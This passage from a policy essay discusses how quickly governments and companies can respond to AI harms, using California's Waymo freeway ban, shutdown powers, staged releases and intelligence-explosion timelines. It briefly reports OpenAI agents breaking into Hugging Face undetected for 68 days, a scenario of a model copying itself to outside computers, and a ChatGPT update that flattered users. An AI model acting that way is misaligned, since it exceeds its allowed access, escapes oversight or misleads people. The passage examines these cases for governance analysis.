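Mengesha sees a wider gap between the companies' plans. Each policy covers what one developer will do about its own models, and hardly any describe how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together once something had gone wrong. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, for example, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Several companies might also be relying on the same few government experts in an emergency, and would discover this only when they all asked for help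 at the same time.

His remedy is a public registry. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Companies, cloud providers and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. To discourage empty promises, companies might put up money they would lose if they failed to act.

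Nobody has tried such a registry for AI. Experiments on shared dangers give some reason to think it could help, because people contribute much less to preventing a disaster when they don't know what threshold would trigger it, even if they all want to cooperate. A registry would let each company see what the others intended to do, though it would not locate the threshold. The filings might reveal trade secrets or weaknesses, so Mengesha would restrict who can read them.

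### Why California acted quickly against Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 that week, and that another seemed to try to get past a highway patrol operation to hold back traffic. The order took effect within days of these incidents. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway rides outside California.

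California banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways without waiting for an injury. The Department of Motor Vehicles acted because it had found an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Noticing the problem and agreeing on its cause took almost no time, because the cars were on a public road and everyone knew which company operated them.

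The restriction took effect quickly because Waymo already needed a permit. The department added the restriction to that permit without a new law, and Waymo could withdraw its cars at once. The threat of losing a permit was also credible. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that Cruise, another driverless car company, had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

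The order barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets, and Waymo can return to freeways once it shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Because the order was narrow and easy to correct, a mistake would do less harm, so the department needed less certainty before it acted.

The loop looks slower if the count starts on 18 May, 177 days before the order, when Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones. The department says restrictions and corrective measures followed, but they evidently did not solve the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

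Acting quickly can also do harm. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that were equally true on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers could injure more people than the ban protects. But an overall crash rate is weak evidence about the danger to construction crews, who had not chosen to take the risk.

Chatbots lack most of the features that made this case fast. Their harms usually happen in private, the cause is often disputed, and their developers generally have no permit that a state can restrict.

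### Powers and plans for an emergency

California has prepared for even faster action on driverless cars. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, driverless car companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that a company may have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars break this rule. Writing the law and the regulations took much longer, but the state did that work in advance.

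American politicians have proposed similar powers over AI models. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress that would require the biggest companies to be able to shut down their strongest models. In California, a report that Governor Newsom requested from experts proposes letting the state order such a shutdown if a model is dangerous. The order would work on a company's own servers but not on copies that other people had downloaded.

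Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once required for hazardous waste. Such rules give officials a reason to finish on time, and they could have substituted for the EU's technical standards when those were late. But a legislature can still postpone rules that are set to take effect automatically. The AI Act's high-risk requirements were, and six days before they were due to apply, lawmakers postponed them.

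Emergency plans save time by settling who does what. China divides its emergency response into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 it issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI and sets four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and security rather than catastrophes. Practice matters too. Two exercises run by the Institute for Security and Technology, which included elements of a loss-of-control incident, exposed a serious gap in how well people understood the consequences.

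Officials who have powers to act quickly can also abuse them quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a government could use badly written rules to slow every AI company except a favoured one. Acting quickly can also worsen swings if officials issue a second order before they have seen what the first one does.

### Driving more slowly

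The driver in *Limits to Growth* can cope with a fogged windscreen by slowing down. For AI, slowing down means making capabilities double more slowly. If a government needs a year to respond and wants capabilities to no more than double in that time, the doubling time must be at least twelve months, more than three times the current 3.6 months. Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period.

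A pause gives a response that is already on its way more time to arrive, but growth is as fast as before once the pause ends. A six-month pause is therefore most useful if a safeguard will be ready within six months, or if people use the time to shorten later delays.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. They would then halt development until researchers know how to proceed safely, which might take decades. One can support building the switch without supporting the halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this first step "building the brakes" and supports it as a way to keep the option of stopping if stronger evidence appears. If governments began building the brakes only after deciding to stop, the time needed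 to build them would add to the delivery delay.

The main objection is that rivals would not slow down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best systems within months. Even with uranium to track, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

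Barnett and Scher reply that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which governments could monitor, though they accept that this could change. Both sides may be right, because controls on chips might slow the leading companies but are unlikely to stop others from eventually reaching abilities that those companies already have. As Tan's model suggests, a company that slows down alone leaves its rivals' incentives unchanged, so any agreement would need a way for each party to check on the others.

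The other objection is that slowing AI would itself lead to deaths. Suppose slowing it by a year postpones treatments that would save 100,000 people a year. The slowdown would then save more lives than it loses, on average, only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who agree on the goal can still disagree about the slowdown. Slowing only the most dangerous abilities would postpone fewer treatments, if developers can separate those abilities from the useful ones.

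### Making lateness less harmful

A company can limit the damage from a late discovery by releasing a product to a small share of its users first. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter people reached all 500 million weekly users within about a day. If OpenAI had started with 1 percent of them, 5 million people would have had the update during the two days the company took to notice the problem.

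Each stage of a staged release has to last longer than it takes to notice harm. If a company expands a release from 1 percent of users to 10 percent after a week and to everyone a week later, a harm that takes a month to appear will show up only after everyone has the product. A small first group is also unlikely to reveal rare harms or harms that depend on many people using a system at once.

Delays are also less dangerous when people can go back to what they had before. A hospital that adopts an AI system can keep its old procedures and practise them occasionally. This costs money every year and saves money only if the system fails.

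Helen Toner applies a similar idea to society as a whole. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she considers using "adaptation buffers" more realistic and less authoritarian than stopping dangerous abilities from spreading, which others argue governments must do because AI could help terrorists so much. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. During that time, software companies could use a new hacking model to find and repair their own flaws before criminals get anything as good. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also favour adaptation, alongside limits on AI itself. They argue that such limits become less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that they block good uses as well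 as bad ones.

The buffer may be short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Four months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but not to build a vaccine factory. The buffer starts when a company first has the ability, even if nobody else knows. If defenders learned of it after 68 days, as long as OpenAI took to discover what its agents were doing, more than half of the four months would be gone. If a company publishes a model's weights on the day it announces a new ability, there is no buffer.

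### Can AI speed up government?

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments find safe ways to use AI in their own work. AI could, for instance, help officials sort incident reports or compare a draft law with existing ones. It seems well suited to reading Japan's 830 breach reports, which the regulator took weeks to total and publish.

Faster research and drafting would shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, of which officials spend 6 on research and drafting and 18 on consultation, bargaining and preparing for enforcement. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the rule would still take almost 19 months. Some of the remaining time is necessary, because people affected by a rule need a chance to read it and object.

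Relying on AI here also has risks. Officials might be unable to check its advice, and the companies they regulate might have built it. Chan and colleagues add that a leader normally needs many people's cooperation to run a state, which limits abuses of power. Automating those people's work would weaken that limit.

### If AI speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to speed up their own work. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI did nearly all AI research and development. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. They call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months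 or less.

The loop could also slow down because new ideas get harder to find. Economists use $r$ to denote the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half after full automation.

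Those estimates use limited data, and other constraints may well slow progress. Experiments need computing power, some training runs take three months or more, and AI may be unable to do certain tasks. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

A tenfold acceleration would make most of the remedies above too slow. If the growth of time horizons also sped up tenfold, they would double every 11 days instead of every 3.6 months. The longest delay that someone could manage while reacting only to old information would shrink from 5.2 months to about 16 days. No legislature could draft a law in that time, so governments would have to rely on triggers, powers and plans prepared in advance. California's ordinary 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would alone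 use up almost all of those 16 days.
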